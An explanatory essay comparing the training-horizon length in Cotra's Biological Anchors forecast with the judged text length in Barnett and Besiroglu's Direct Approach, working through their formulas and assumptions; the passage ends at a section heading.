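# Training horizon in Biological Anchors and judged text length in the Direct Approach: two length quantities in AI compute forecasts

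## What are the two methods, and where does a length enter each?

A compute-requirement forecast estimates when a certain kind of AI will arrive. The forecaster first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then works out in what year somebody could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The forecasts here concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

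Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch set out the Direct Approach in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). The first step of each method depends on a length that the forecasters largely had to guess. Cotra's is a length of experience from which a model learns, and Barnett and Besiroglu's is a length of text that a judge reads.

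Epoch AI's May 2022 summary of Cotra's work gives the usual reasons for counting computation. Many algorithms that succeeded in the last decade were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation to run them on. Computation is also easy to measure, unlike "better ideas" and "better data".

The second step estimates when developers will be able to afford the required computation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. If transformative AI needs 10^31 FLOP, the gap is a factor of 10^8. Developers close it in eight years if the computation they can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. At 3.6-fold a year, the rate that the retrospective attributes to Cotra's forecast, they need more than fourteen years. The actual rate has been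 about 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, and her median date of about 2050 now looks too late. That error is in the second step, while both lengths enter in the first.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a developer gives a neural network a million photographs, each labeled "dog" or "cat". After every guess, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right answer more likely next time. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the model guesses the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word.

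Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Cotra estimated that a person would need about 3,000 years to read that much text.

Developers measure how well a language model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and developers report the average over a large body of text. If "the cat sat on the" is followed by "mat", a model that gave "mat" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and a model that gave it 5% has a loss of 3.0. The average never falls to zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways and no model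 can know which one the writer chose. The part of the loss that remains however large the model and its data become is called the irreducible loss, and the rest, which scaling removes, is the reducible loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The Direct Approach uses one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 after training over 400 language models, a law often named after their model Chinchilla:

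$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the irreducible loss, while *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses central values of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*. With those values, multiplying both parameters and data by ten takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the two reducible terms to 46% and 52% of their previous values, which roughly halves the reducible loss.

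Forecasters who are unsure of a quantity by several orders of magnitude usually describe it with one of two distributions. Cotra used a log-uniform distribution for her length, which gives every order of magnitude within its range the same probability, so the length is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 seconds as between 100 and 1,000. Barnett and Besiroglu used a lognormal distribution for theirs, which is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with most of the probability near the middle.

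### Biological Anchors

Cotra wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she did most of her work on the Biological Anchors report between May 2019, three months after GPT-2's release, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3's. She posted it in September 2020 as a draft for comment. The motive, according to the introduction to her AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), is that people who want to shape the development of powerful AI, or foresee its consequences, need some idea of when it might appear.

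Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not directly measure how much compute it would take. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable with the methods of 2020.

1. Take a model somewhat larger than a brain. Cotra's central estimate is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain itself. A subjective second is the amount of data that corresponds to one second of human experience, or about three tokens for a model that reads.
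2. Estimate how many training examples the model needs. Larger models need more, and Cotra extrapolated the relationship from theory and from existing systems. Her central model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. Choose a length for each example, in subjective seconds. This is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better.
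4. Multiply the three together: FLOP per subjective second, subjective seconds per example, and number of examples.

If the other two numbers stay fixed, examples that last ten times as long therefore require ten times as much training compute. Karnofsky illustrated this with the compute needed for each "try" at a task. A person can tell a dog from a cat in a second but may take months to write a scientific paper, so a million tries at writing papers would require far more compute than a million tries at telling dogs from cats. But he added that a model that has learned only to write a good next sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that short task. This matters a great deal to the estimate, because training would then not require a million tries at whole essays.

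Cotra considered any horizon length from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model rises from about 10^31 FLOP if the assumed horizon is short to about 10^38 FLOP if it is long.

The length does not enter everywhere. Cotra averaged over six "anchors", and the recipe above covers three of them, which differ only in their range of horizon lengths. A fourth keeps the recipe and a long horizon, of a year or more, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining two have no horizon in them, because they count computation directly: one takes the computation in a human brain from birth to the age of 32, the other all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. By the weights that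 Epoch AI lists, the three main anchors carry 65% of Cotra's probability and the genome anchor 10%, so three quarters of her forecast rests on some assumption about the horizon. (The lifetime and evolution anchors carry 15% between them, and Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.)

### The Direct Approach

Cotra had considered a more obvious way to forecast AI, which she called "subjective impressiveness extrapolation". A forecaster judges how impressive current systems are, measures how fast they have been improving, and extends the line to the level that transformative AI would need. Cotra set this method aside, mainly because it was very unclear what the vertical axis of such a graph measured, and different people would have different intuitions about it.

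Barnett quoted this passage in his 2023 post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* and proposed language model loss as the missing axis. Loss has a definite value, and scaling laws already relate it to computation. The remaining task was to find the loss that corresponds to transformative ability.

Barnett had tried something similar in 2021, when he extended the trend in perplexity (loss on another scale) to the point where it met estimates of human performance. That method was flawed because it in effect equated human level with the irreducible loss, which a model reaches only with infinite parameters and infinite data under the scaling law above. The target therefore has to be slightly above the irreducible loss, and a text length gives the forecaster a principled way to choose how far above.

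1. Choose a task that would be transformative if AI could do it cheaply, and whose product is text. Barnett used scientific research, on the simplifying assumption that good papers are the end result of everything else that scientists do.
2. Choose the length of text over which the model has to pass for a human expert. For a typical scientific paper Epoch AI arrived at about 5,600 tokens.
3. Calculate the reducible loss at which a judge would need that much text to tell the two apart. The closer the model's probabilities are to those of real text, the less evidence each token carries and the more of them the judge has to read. A further factor allows for human judges, who use the evidence less well than an ideal one would.
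4. Use the scaling law to find the computation that brings the loss down to that level.

Barnett and Besiroglu illustrated the idea with a chess program whose play a grandmaster can reliably tell from another grandmaster's only after 250 moves, on average. Nearly all games end sooner, so within any one game the program passes for a grandmaster, and one would expect it to play about as well as one. The method's main assumption is that a model indistinguishable from an expert is also as competent. The converse does not hold, since a program can play superbly in a style that no human would mistake for human. They therefore offered their figure as an upper bound, because training a model to copy experts closely enough is one way to get expert ability, and other ways may take less compute.

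In the Direct Approach, the text length sets the reducible loss a model must reach, whereas in Cotra's method the length multiplies the training computation. Doubling the text length halves the evidence allowed per token, and therefore the allowed reducible loss. By the arithmetic given earlier, halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the computation.

Barnett offered the Direct Approach as an alternative to Cotra's method. He considered her distribution over the computation needed "relatively uninformative" because it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. He also thought that her method had too many free parameters, and that it understated the uncertainty about dates by using single values for the rates at which algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. He and Besiroglu added that forecasts from biology are hard to test because they normally yield a prediction only for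 human-level AI, not for earlier stages. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs and can be applied to modest tasks such as chess, and experiments on human judges could narrow at least one of its unknowns.

The complaint about breadth is persuasive only if the replacement is narrower, which is not obvious. Barnett's personal central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with a hard upper bound of about 10^40. But the distribution he calculated with Besiroglu gave noticeable probability to amounts below 10^25 FLOP. Developers had already used such amounts without producing anything transformative, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to correct for this afterwards. Barnett thought the framework would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that existing models were probably worse.

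### One word for two lengths

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett called his text length a "horizon length", or "k-horizon", meaning the span over which the most complex reasoning in a task should emerge. For scientific research, he put it at the length of a paper, between 3,000 and 10,000 words. His report with Besiroglu uses the term "requisite k-performance" for the same threshold. Cotra's estimate also has a horizon length, which was its most uncertain number, and she too had pictured a transformative model as something like an automated scientist.

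The two lengths can share a unit. At three tokens a second, a 5,600-token paper takes about half an hour to read, so one could enter Barnett's length in Cotra's formula as roughly 1,900 subjective seconds. The result would be meaningful only if the two lengths correspond, which is uncertain because one describes how a model learns and the other how a judge detects the model. A separate question is how much of each method's spread, in orders of magnitude of FLOP, comes from its length.

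## What is the effective horizon length, and how does it set the compute estimate?

Cotra's effective horizon length, *H*, is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, at a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model improved or worsened its performance. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes this definition.

In her AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Cotra framed the question more simply as what counts as one data point. A language model predicts a word and gets feedback immediately. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student may spend an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer, and an animal lives for years before it reproduces or fails to. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later study from Epoch, compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback comes in under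 a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. These two horizons could differ by eight orders of magnitude.

*H* depends on more than the length of the task. It can also be longer when feedback is sparse or comes from a proxy that tracks the real goal poorly, or when the consequences of an action take a long time to play out. Chance can hide those consequences, as in poker, where a slightly better player needs many hands to show it. Some inputs are also rare but very important. A driving program could cover an enormous distance before anyone learned whether a change had made it better at avoiding a child in the road. Cotra expected horizons to be longer in reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives rewards, than in predicting text.

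Although the definition covers noise as well as delay, Cotra treated them differently when she estimated *H*. A program that classifies photographs and receives feedback on only half its guesses needs more photographs, but it can process them all at once, because no guess depends on the one before. By contrast, nobody can judge an attempt at making coffee until someone has walked to the kitchen, put the pot on, waited for it to boil and poured. Filan asked why this difference should matter for an estimate of total computation, which is the same whether a computer does the work in parallel or in sequence. Cotra answered that she was willing to assume future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons had been growing. Atari programs in 2015 had horizons of about 7 seconds, and the StarCraft and Dota programs of 2020 had horizons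 of between 5 and 10 minutes.

Readers of the draft found the units confusing. One pointed out that "how much data" suggests a quantity of information, but Cotra gave *H* in seconds, and in her formula it has to mean seconds per training example. These three descriptions agree once we fix the rate at which a person takes in the data. A 40-word passage takes a little over ten subjective seconds to read at the speed in Epoch AI's summary, three or four words a second. If the model gets one piece of feedback on the whole passage, the passage is also one training example. The conversion is more arbitrary for data that people do not normally read or watch, such as protein sequences.

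Another reader asked why the amount of training data should rise in proportion to *H*. Cotra had reasoned that if it takes twice as much data to judge one change to the model, the whole training run should need twice as much. The reader thought *H* resembled the optimal batch size, the number of examples a training program should average over before each change, and expected a more complicated relationship. Cotra agreed that the form of the function was uncertain. She said this doubt had implicitly led her to put more weight on short horizons and on the possibility that all her anchors were too low. But she still predicted proportionality in clean artificial cases. For example, inserting a blank screen after every frame of an Atari game should double the compute needed for training. Researchers have since tested the assumption on small problems.

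### Not the same as METR's time horizon

Since 2025, "time horizon" has usually referred to a different quantity, measured by the evaluation group METR: how long people need for tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) explains that this is an amount of human labor, not how long a model can work on its own. It measures what a trained model can do, whereas *H* is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training.

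Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis is that developers could train a transformative model on feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* argues that existing models rule out the short-horizon estimate, because they already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. This does not follow, because it treats the time feedback takes to arrive in training and the time a task takes people as one quantity. If models that learned mostly from feedback within seconds or minutes can now do hours of work, that is some evidence for Cotra's hypothesis.

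The two may still be causally related. AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, suggested that models struggle with long tasks because they practice so few of them, with perhaps 90% of training spent on next-token prediction and another 9% on simple coding problems and short essays. The group acknowledged in a footnote that Cotra's definition differs from its own.

### The formula, term by term

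As a formula, Cotra's recipe for training compute is

$$\text{Train FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, *H* is the number of subjective seconds per training example, and *KP^α* is the number of examples, which depends on the parameter count *P*.

*F* is about 10^16. Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, about 10^15 FLOP per second. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Processing inside the neurons could add to this, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to use a thousand times more compute than a synapse for this processing to dominate. Cotra then adjusted the estimate in both directions. A transformative model might need somewhat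 less ability than a person, which could lower the estimate by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes, so she raised it by a couple of orders of magnitude. The net result is one order of magnitude more than the brain.

*P* is about 3 × 10^14. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, in line with how often synapses fire and how fast people read and react. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, and she chose about 30.

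*K* is about 1,700 and *α* about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs only 6.3 times as many examples. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 22 examples per parameter, and one with 3 × 10^14 needs about 2. The exponent came largely from work that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Cotra noted in 2022 that the later Chinchilla results put it at 1. Using 1 while keeping the formula's prediction for a model of GPT-3's size increases the data needed for the central transformative model by a factor of about 4.4. This correction is small compared with the nine orders of magnitude over which Cotra considered *H* plausible.

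Multiplying everything except *H* gives the cost of each subjective second in the horizon:

$$10^{16} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP if one second of experience is enough to judge a change, and 2 × 10^38 FLOP if judging it takes a year of experience.

A tenfold error in *F* matters more than a tenfold error in *H*, because a model that performs more computation also tends to have more parameters and so needs more examples. Raising *F* and *P* together by a factor of ten raises the total by a factor of 63. Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power, which enters all her anchors, was the most important number to get right, followed by the horizon. The horizon is the more uncertain of the two, since Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power leaves only a couple of orders of magnitude open.

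Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need several hours to play a new game well, and she set *H* at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She doubted that a model much smaller than a mouse's brain could learn complex new behavior at all, so she took one between a bee and a mouse in size, with *F* at 10^11 and *P* at 3 × 10^9. The calculation is then

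$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The report's version of this line mistakenly uses 10^11 as the parameter count, which would give about 4 × 10^26. Only 3 × 10^9 gives the result that Cotra stated. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, training the model would cost $200 million. It would need about 65 billion hour-long examples, or more than seven million years of play.

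### Why the horizon might be years

Cotra thought a transformative model would need the same kind of ability as the video-game model, on a larger scale. By her definition, a transformative model would make the economy grow ten times faster, so one trained in 2020 would have doubled the economy by about 2024. She thought a single model could do this either by taking over a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering and quickly developing other technologies that raise growth. In both cases, it would meet problems that its training data had not covered and would have to learn about them roughly as efficiently as a person does.

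Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, learns far less efficiently than people do. Professional players of StarCraft or Dota train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 years of StarCraft and OpenAI Five played 7,000 years of Dota. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without finding a way to make it learn from much less data, and Cotra thought it unlikely that they would soon write a learning algorithm that matched people. She expected them to rely instead on meta-learning, in which gradient descent searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning new skills.

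To select for this ability, a training program has to measure how well a model learns. If a skill takes months to acquire, it may take months of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. Cotra believed that natural selection had worked on a similar timescale. Many animals learn things that their ancestors never had to do. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide the blind or herd sheep. She took this as a sign that evolution had improved the capacity to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years on average. Her "naive" default was therefore that *H* for meta-learning is also months or years.

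Cotra used evolution only to estimate the time needed for one comparison, and took the number of comparisons from the scaling law. The premise that training would take as much compute as evolution did belongs to a separate anchor.

She described two forms such training might take. Several copies of a model could compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Or a model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would then judge the result. Developers would have to run the model much faster than human speed, or the training would take too long.

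In 2020 nobody had shown a model learning something that would take a person more than a few minutes to learn. Cotra thought her framework could explain this, since even the video-game model would have cost $200 million and earned little. But the same fact also fits the view that meta-learning does not work, so it is weak evidence for the long horizon.

The step from generation times to horizon lengths is the most doubtful part of the argument. Natural selection could compare two brains only by how many offspring each animal left, which is a slow and very noisy test. A developer can give a model something to learn and grade it the same day. Cotra noted in discussing her evolution anchor that developers could design much cleaner tests of the behavior they want. Generation times may therefore show how long the comparison takes when nobody has designed the test, so they may be closer to an upper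 limit on the horizon than to a default.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors* gives another reason to doubt horizons of years. Most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do, and a chain of employees who each stay for less than a year can still do valuable work. This argument is about task length, but it also bears on *H* if each part of a project can supply its own feedback.

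### Why it might be minutes or hours

Cotra thought that models trained on short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. One of her examples is customer service, where a cautious estimate of the horizon would be the length of a call, a few minutes. The horizon for the whole job is probably much shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English, for which *H* is close to one token, and because the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

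Other jobs divide naturally into episodes. A venture capitalist learns about a company, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next one. A model that did this well could be valuable even if it could not maintain a professional relationship for years.

Even when the real consequences are years away, people can sometimes supply earlier feedback. A model learning to imitate experts can get feedback on how closely each piece of its behavior matches theirs. The Direct Approach sets a similar standard for text. Human overseers can also reward actions that they expect to turn out well. Cotra compared this with adults getting children to brush their teeth. A small child cares mainly about immediate approval, while the adult knows that brushing prevents dental problems later. This second method depends on overseers who can recognize a good step, which is harder in original research.

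Developers might also train a model on short steps of reasoning. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can explain the decision as a series of short inferences about the offer, the company's value and its prospects of finding more users. A model could learn to make such inferences, combine many of them to reach a decision, and then learn to produce the decision directly. DeepMind trained AlphaZero in much the same way. The program searched through many possible sequences of moves, and its network learned to predict what the search would choose.

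Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of addition on small numbers can apply them to numbers of any length. People also plan for periods longer than a generation, although natural selection could hardly have selected for this ability directly.

Finally, long-horizon behavior may be simple enough to need few examples. Cotra imagined a robot that must learn to control a complicated body and then discover that only walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. The robot needs many short examples to learn to walk, but very few long ones to learn to keep going left. If one example in 10,000 lasts 10,000 steps and the rest last one step, the average length is about 2 steps. OpenAI's Dota program may be a real case. Cotra puts its horizon at about two minutes, while a game lasts about twenty. It still beat strong human players, largely because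 its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra expected that developers would need years to build up the tools and experience to exploit all this. She thought they were more likely to be able to reduce the horizon to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and noted that a more accurate model would shift probability toward short horizons over time.

### Averaging over mixed horizons

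A transformative model would probably learn some things from predicting the next word and others from the outcome of a long project, but the formula uses a single *H*. *H* therefore has to be an average over all the training examples, and a small share of very long examples can dominate it. Cotra had heard three views on how large the average would be.

On one view, nearly all the training compute goes into learning to predict what comes next. The model can then reuse the concepts it has learned in many other tasks after a little extra training, so *H* stays close to the horizon of prediction.

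On another view, some fixed fraction of the training examples has to be long, because only long examples teach a model to learn new skills over months or years. If 1% of the examples last a year, the average is at least 3.7 days, however short the rest are. If 10% do, it is more than five weeks. The average is also long if the examples are spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. With equal numbers lasting 1 second, 10 seconds and so on up to a billion seconds, it is 3.5 years. Cotra was most sympathetic to this view when she began her investigation, but was very uncertain by the end.

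The remaining view is a compromise in which short skills transfer to longer ones, but imperfectly. A fraction *q* of the examples has the shortest horizon. The same fraction of what remains has the next shortest, and so on. Cotra's results follow if the horizons run from 1 second to a billion seconds in steps of ten, and the longest takes whatever is left over:

$$H = \sum_{i=0}^{8} q(1-q)^i\,10^i + (1-q)^9\,10^9$$

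*H* is 4.4 years when *q* = 0.2 and 15 minutes when *q* = 0.8, which differ by a factor of about 150,000. The choice between these values of *q* therefore changes the compute estimate by more than five orders of magnitude.

Even at *q* = 0.8, examples lasting a billion seconds contribute more than half of the 15-minute average, though only about one example in two million is that long. With each step up the scale, examples become ten times longer and five times rarer, so their total contribution doubles. The two effects cancel only when *q* reaches 0.9, and *H* then falls to about 9 seconds. Nobody has a good way to measure *q*, and the belief that "most" examples can be short is consistent with a horizon of either seconds or minutes.

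The genome offers one way to limit the share of long examples. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution cannot have stored much in it about how to learn over a lifetime. Cotra found this reading of her genome anchor more plausible than the idea that researchers would soon build a network with so few parameters. But it also implies that training the video-game model should have cost only two or three million dollars, because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's and the model would need one hour-long example for each byte. Nobody had managed to train such a model despite various attempts, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

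### Ranges, medians and weights

Cotra could not settle on one horizon, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges and gave *H* a log-uniform distribution within each. The table compares her median compute for each range with the result of putting central values into the formula.

| Range | *H* in subjective seconds | Median *H* | Cotra's median compute (FLOP) | Formula with central values (FLOP) | Weight |
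|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 2 × 10^32 | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^35 | 30% |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 1 year | 10^38 | 2 × 10^38 | 15% |

The long range starts at 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra's text gives its lower end as 8.8 hours, but this must be another slip, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range. A log-uniform distribution from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of 65 days, not the year she stated, and would span more than the three orders of magnitude she intended for every range. When Cotra released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the report might well contain errors and that its numbers were still "very much in flux".

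The two compute columns differ for another reason. Cotra's Python model combined whole probability distributions for *F*, *H*, *P*, *K* and *α* and took the median of the result, instead of multiplying central values. That median can differ from the product of the separate medians, especially when some distributions are skewed or, like those for *F* and *P*, depend on each other. It is about a twentieth of the product for the short range and about half for the long range. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update gave the report's median data requirement as 22 trillion examples, whereas the central values imply about 650 trillion. The smaller number would account for the gap in the short range, but not for the figures in the other two. The formula is good enough for rough calculations, but it gives higher values than the published medians.

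The weights reflect how much Cotra thought the shortcuts would shorten the horizon. She regarded the long range as a "naive" default that erred on the conservative side. She found it highly plausible that imitation, feedback and the other methods would shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, which leads to the medium range, and less plausible that they would shorten it by five or six. She therefore gave the medium range 30%, the most weight of any anchor. She gave the short range 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the compute. The long range received 15%.

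Epoch AI's summary swaps Cotra's weights for the short and long ranges, whose medians it gives as 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP. Cotra assigned about 35% in total to the three hypotheses that require the least compute. With 5% on the lifetime anchor and 10% on the genome anchor, that leaves 20% for the short range. A weighted average of the logarithms of the median horizons corresponds to about 5 hours with Cotra's weights and about 15 hours with the swapped ones.

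In 2022, Cotra gave the prospect of training on short horizons as one reason for expecting transformative AI sooner than she had before.

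## How many tokens must a judge read, and how does that set the compute estimate?

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to tell its output reliably from a human expert's. A sample is a token of text or a move in a chess game. Their imaginary chess program has a k-performance of 250, meaning that a judge needs 250 moves on average. The required text length, *k*, is the k-performance a language model would have to reach to count as transformative.

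K-performance depends on the judge as well as the model. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore start with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the human and the model are to produce each token, and then account for the weaknesses of human judges.

### How an ideal judge decides

The judge's procedure dates from the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then government analysts, took the problem to Abraham Wald. Wald's solution, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), was a test in which the observer weighs the evidence after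 every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

In the test for text, the judge starts with even odds that the author is a human or the model. After each token, the judge divides the probability that the human would have written it by the probability that the model would have, and multiplies the odds by the result. Suppose the human is twice as likely as the model to write the first token, three times as likely to write the second, half as likely to write the third, and four times as likely to write the fourth. The odds in favor of a human go to 2 to 1, then 6 to 1, then 3 to 1, then 12 to 1. A judge who requires odds of 10 to 1 stops there and answers "human".

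The test is easier to analyze if the judge adds logarithms instead of multiplying odds. The four tokens then contribute 0.69, 1.10, −0.69 and 1.39, for a total of 2.48. The judge stops when the total rises above ln(10), about 2.30, or falls below −2.30. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The ideal judge therefore sets a lower limit on how much text any judge would need.

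When a human is writing, the average amount that a token adds to the total is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the human writes token *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model does. By a theorem of Wald's, the average total when the judge stops equals the average number of tokens read times the KL divergence. If the judge stops at a total close to 2.30, the average number of tokens read is about 2.30 divided by the KL divergence.

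A model's cross-entropy loss on human text equals the entropy of that text, meaning its inherent unpredictability, plus the KL divergence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, interpreted the irreducible loss *E* in their scaling law as this entropy. If they were right, the KL divergence is the reducible loss, *L* − *E*, and

$$\text{tokens needed by the ideal judge} \approx \frac{\ln 10}{L - E}$$

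*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses the formula in this form. The scaling law gives Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a reducible loss of about 0.25, so an ideal judge would identify it after about nine tokens.

### Extending the test to language

Wald's test assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution, but each word in a text depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu instead assume that language is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the statistical patterns are the same wherever one starts reading, and ergodic means that any sufficiently long text has the same averages as the language as a whole. Liu compares an ergodic speaker to someone who has only one speech, of which listeners hear different parts. Under these two assumptions, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem implies that the average evidence per token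 approaches a constant as the text gets longer. The judge can then use the same formula, as long as each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it.

Real language satisfies neither assumption exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* accepts ergodicity as a reasonable approximation but suggests that texts containing new scientific discoveries might be an exception. The theorem also describes very long texts, while a paper has only a few thousand tokens. If a model writes fluent sentences but its argument becomes incoherent, most of the evidence against it will come late in the paper, and an average over all tokens will not show this.

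Developers measure loss on human text, so the reducible loss is the average evidence per token when a human is the author. But k-performance concerns text that the model wrote, where the average evidence per token is the reverse divergence, with *p* and *q* exchanged. The two divergences are nearly equal when *p* and *q* are close everywhere, and Liu treats them as equal.

They can differ widely if the model's faults are rare but obvious, like the badly drawn hands in AI-generated pictures that the *Review* mentions. For example, a model might write exactly as a human does, except that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being something no human would write. If a human wrote the text, each normal token makes the judge slightly more confident of that, and the judge reaches 10-to-1 odds after about 23,000 tokens, as the formula predicts. If the model wrote it, the judge usually reaches a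 token no human would write before then, and needs only about 9,000 tokens on average. The formula would overstate this model's k-performance by a factor of about 2.6.

Treating *E* as the entropy of text also matters, because *E* is only a constant that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results. If the true entropy were just 0.01 per token lower than *E*, an ideal judge could identify even an infinitely large model after about 230 tokens. Independent estimates of the entropy are far too rough to rule this out. Liu converts the fitted *E* to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates are around 0.8 bits per character, a difference equivalent to about 0.8 per token. Nearly all of those other estimates are upper bounds.

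### The slowdown factor

No human judge knows both distributions exactly, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a slowdown factor, *s*. A human judge needs *s* times as much text as the ideal judge. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* applies this factor to the chess example. If an ideal judge needs 25 moves and *s* is 10, a human judge needs 250.

Barnett and Besiroglu derive the factor from two models of human judgment. In one, the judge considers every token but underreacts, adding only 1/*s* of its evidence to the total. In the other, the judge notices only a fraction 1/*s* of the evidence but gives that part its full weight. For instance, someone looking for artifacts in a picture will miss small differences in individual pixels that would also reveal the picture's origin. Both models multiply the average amount of text the judge needs by *s*, and Barnett and Besiroglu use the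 underreaction model for simplicity.

An underreacting judge would be right more often than an inattentive one, however. An underreacting judge with *s* = 10 who stops at what seem to be 10-to-1 odds actually has evidence for odds of ten billion to one, and would almost never be wrong. The *Review* objects that such a judge could notice the habit and correct for it. An inattentive judge would be wrong about as often as the stated odds imply, and could not recover the missed evidence by becoming bolder. Inattention is therefore a more plausible explanation for a large and lasting slowdown. The *Review* also suggests that people may sometimes take evidence for one author as evidence for the other. A slowdown factor represents such mistakes poorly, because they can lead a judge to stop early and confidently give the wrong answer.

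With a human judge, the model has to bring its reducible loss down to

$$L - E = \frac{s \ln 10}{k}$$

The permitted loss falls as the required text gets longer and rises as the judge gets slower. Only the ratio *k*/*s* matters. This ratio is the length of text over which the model would have to pass with an ideal judge.

### From the permitted loss to compute

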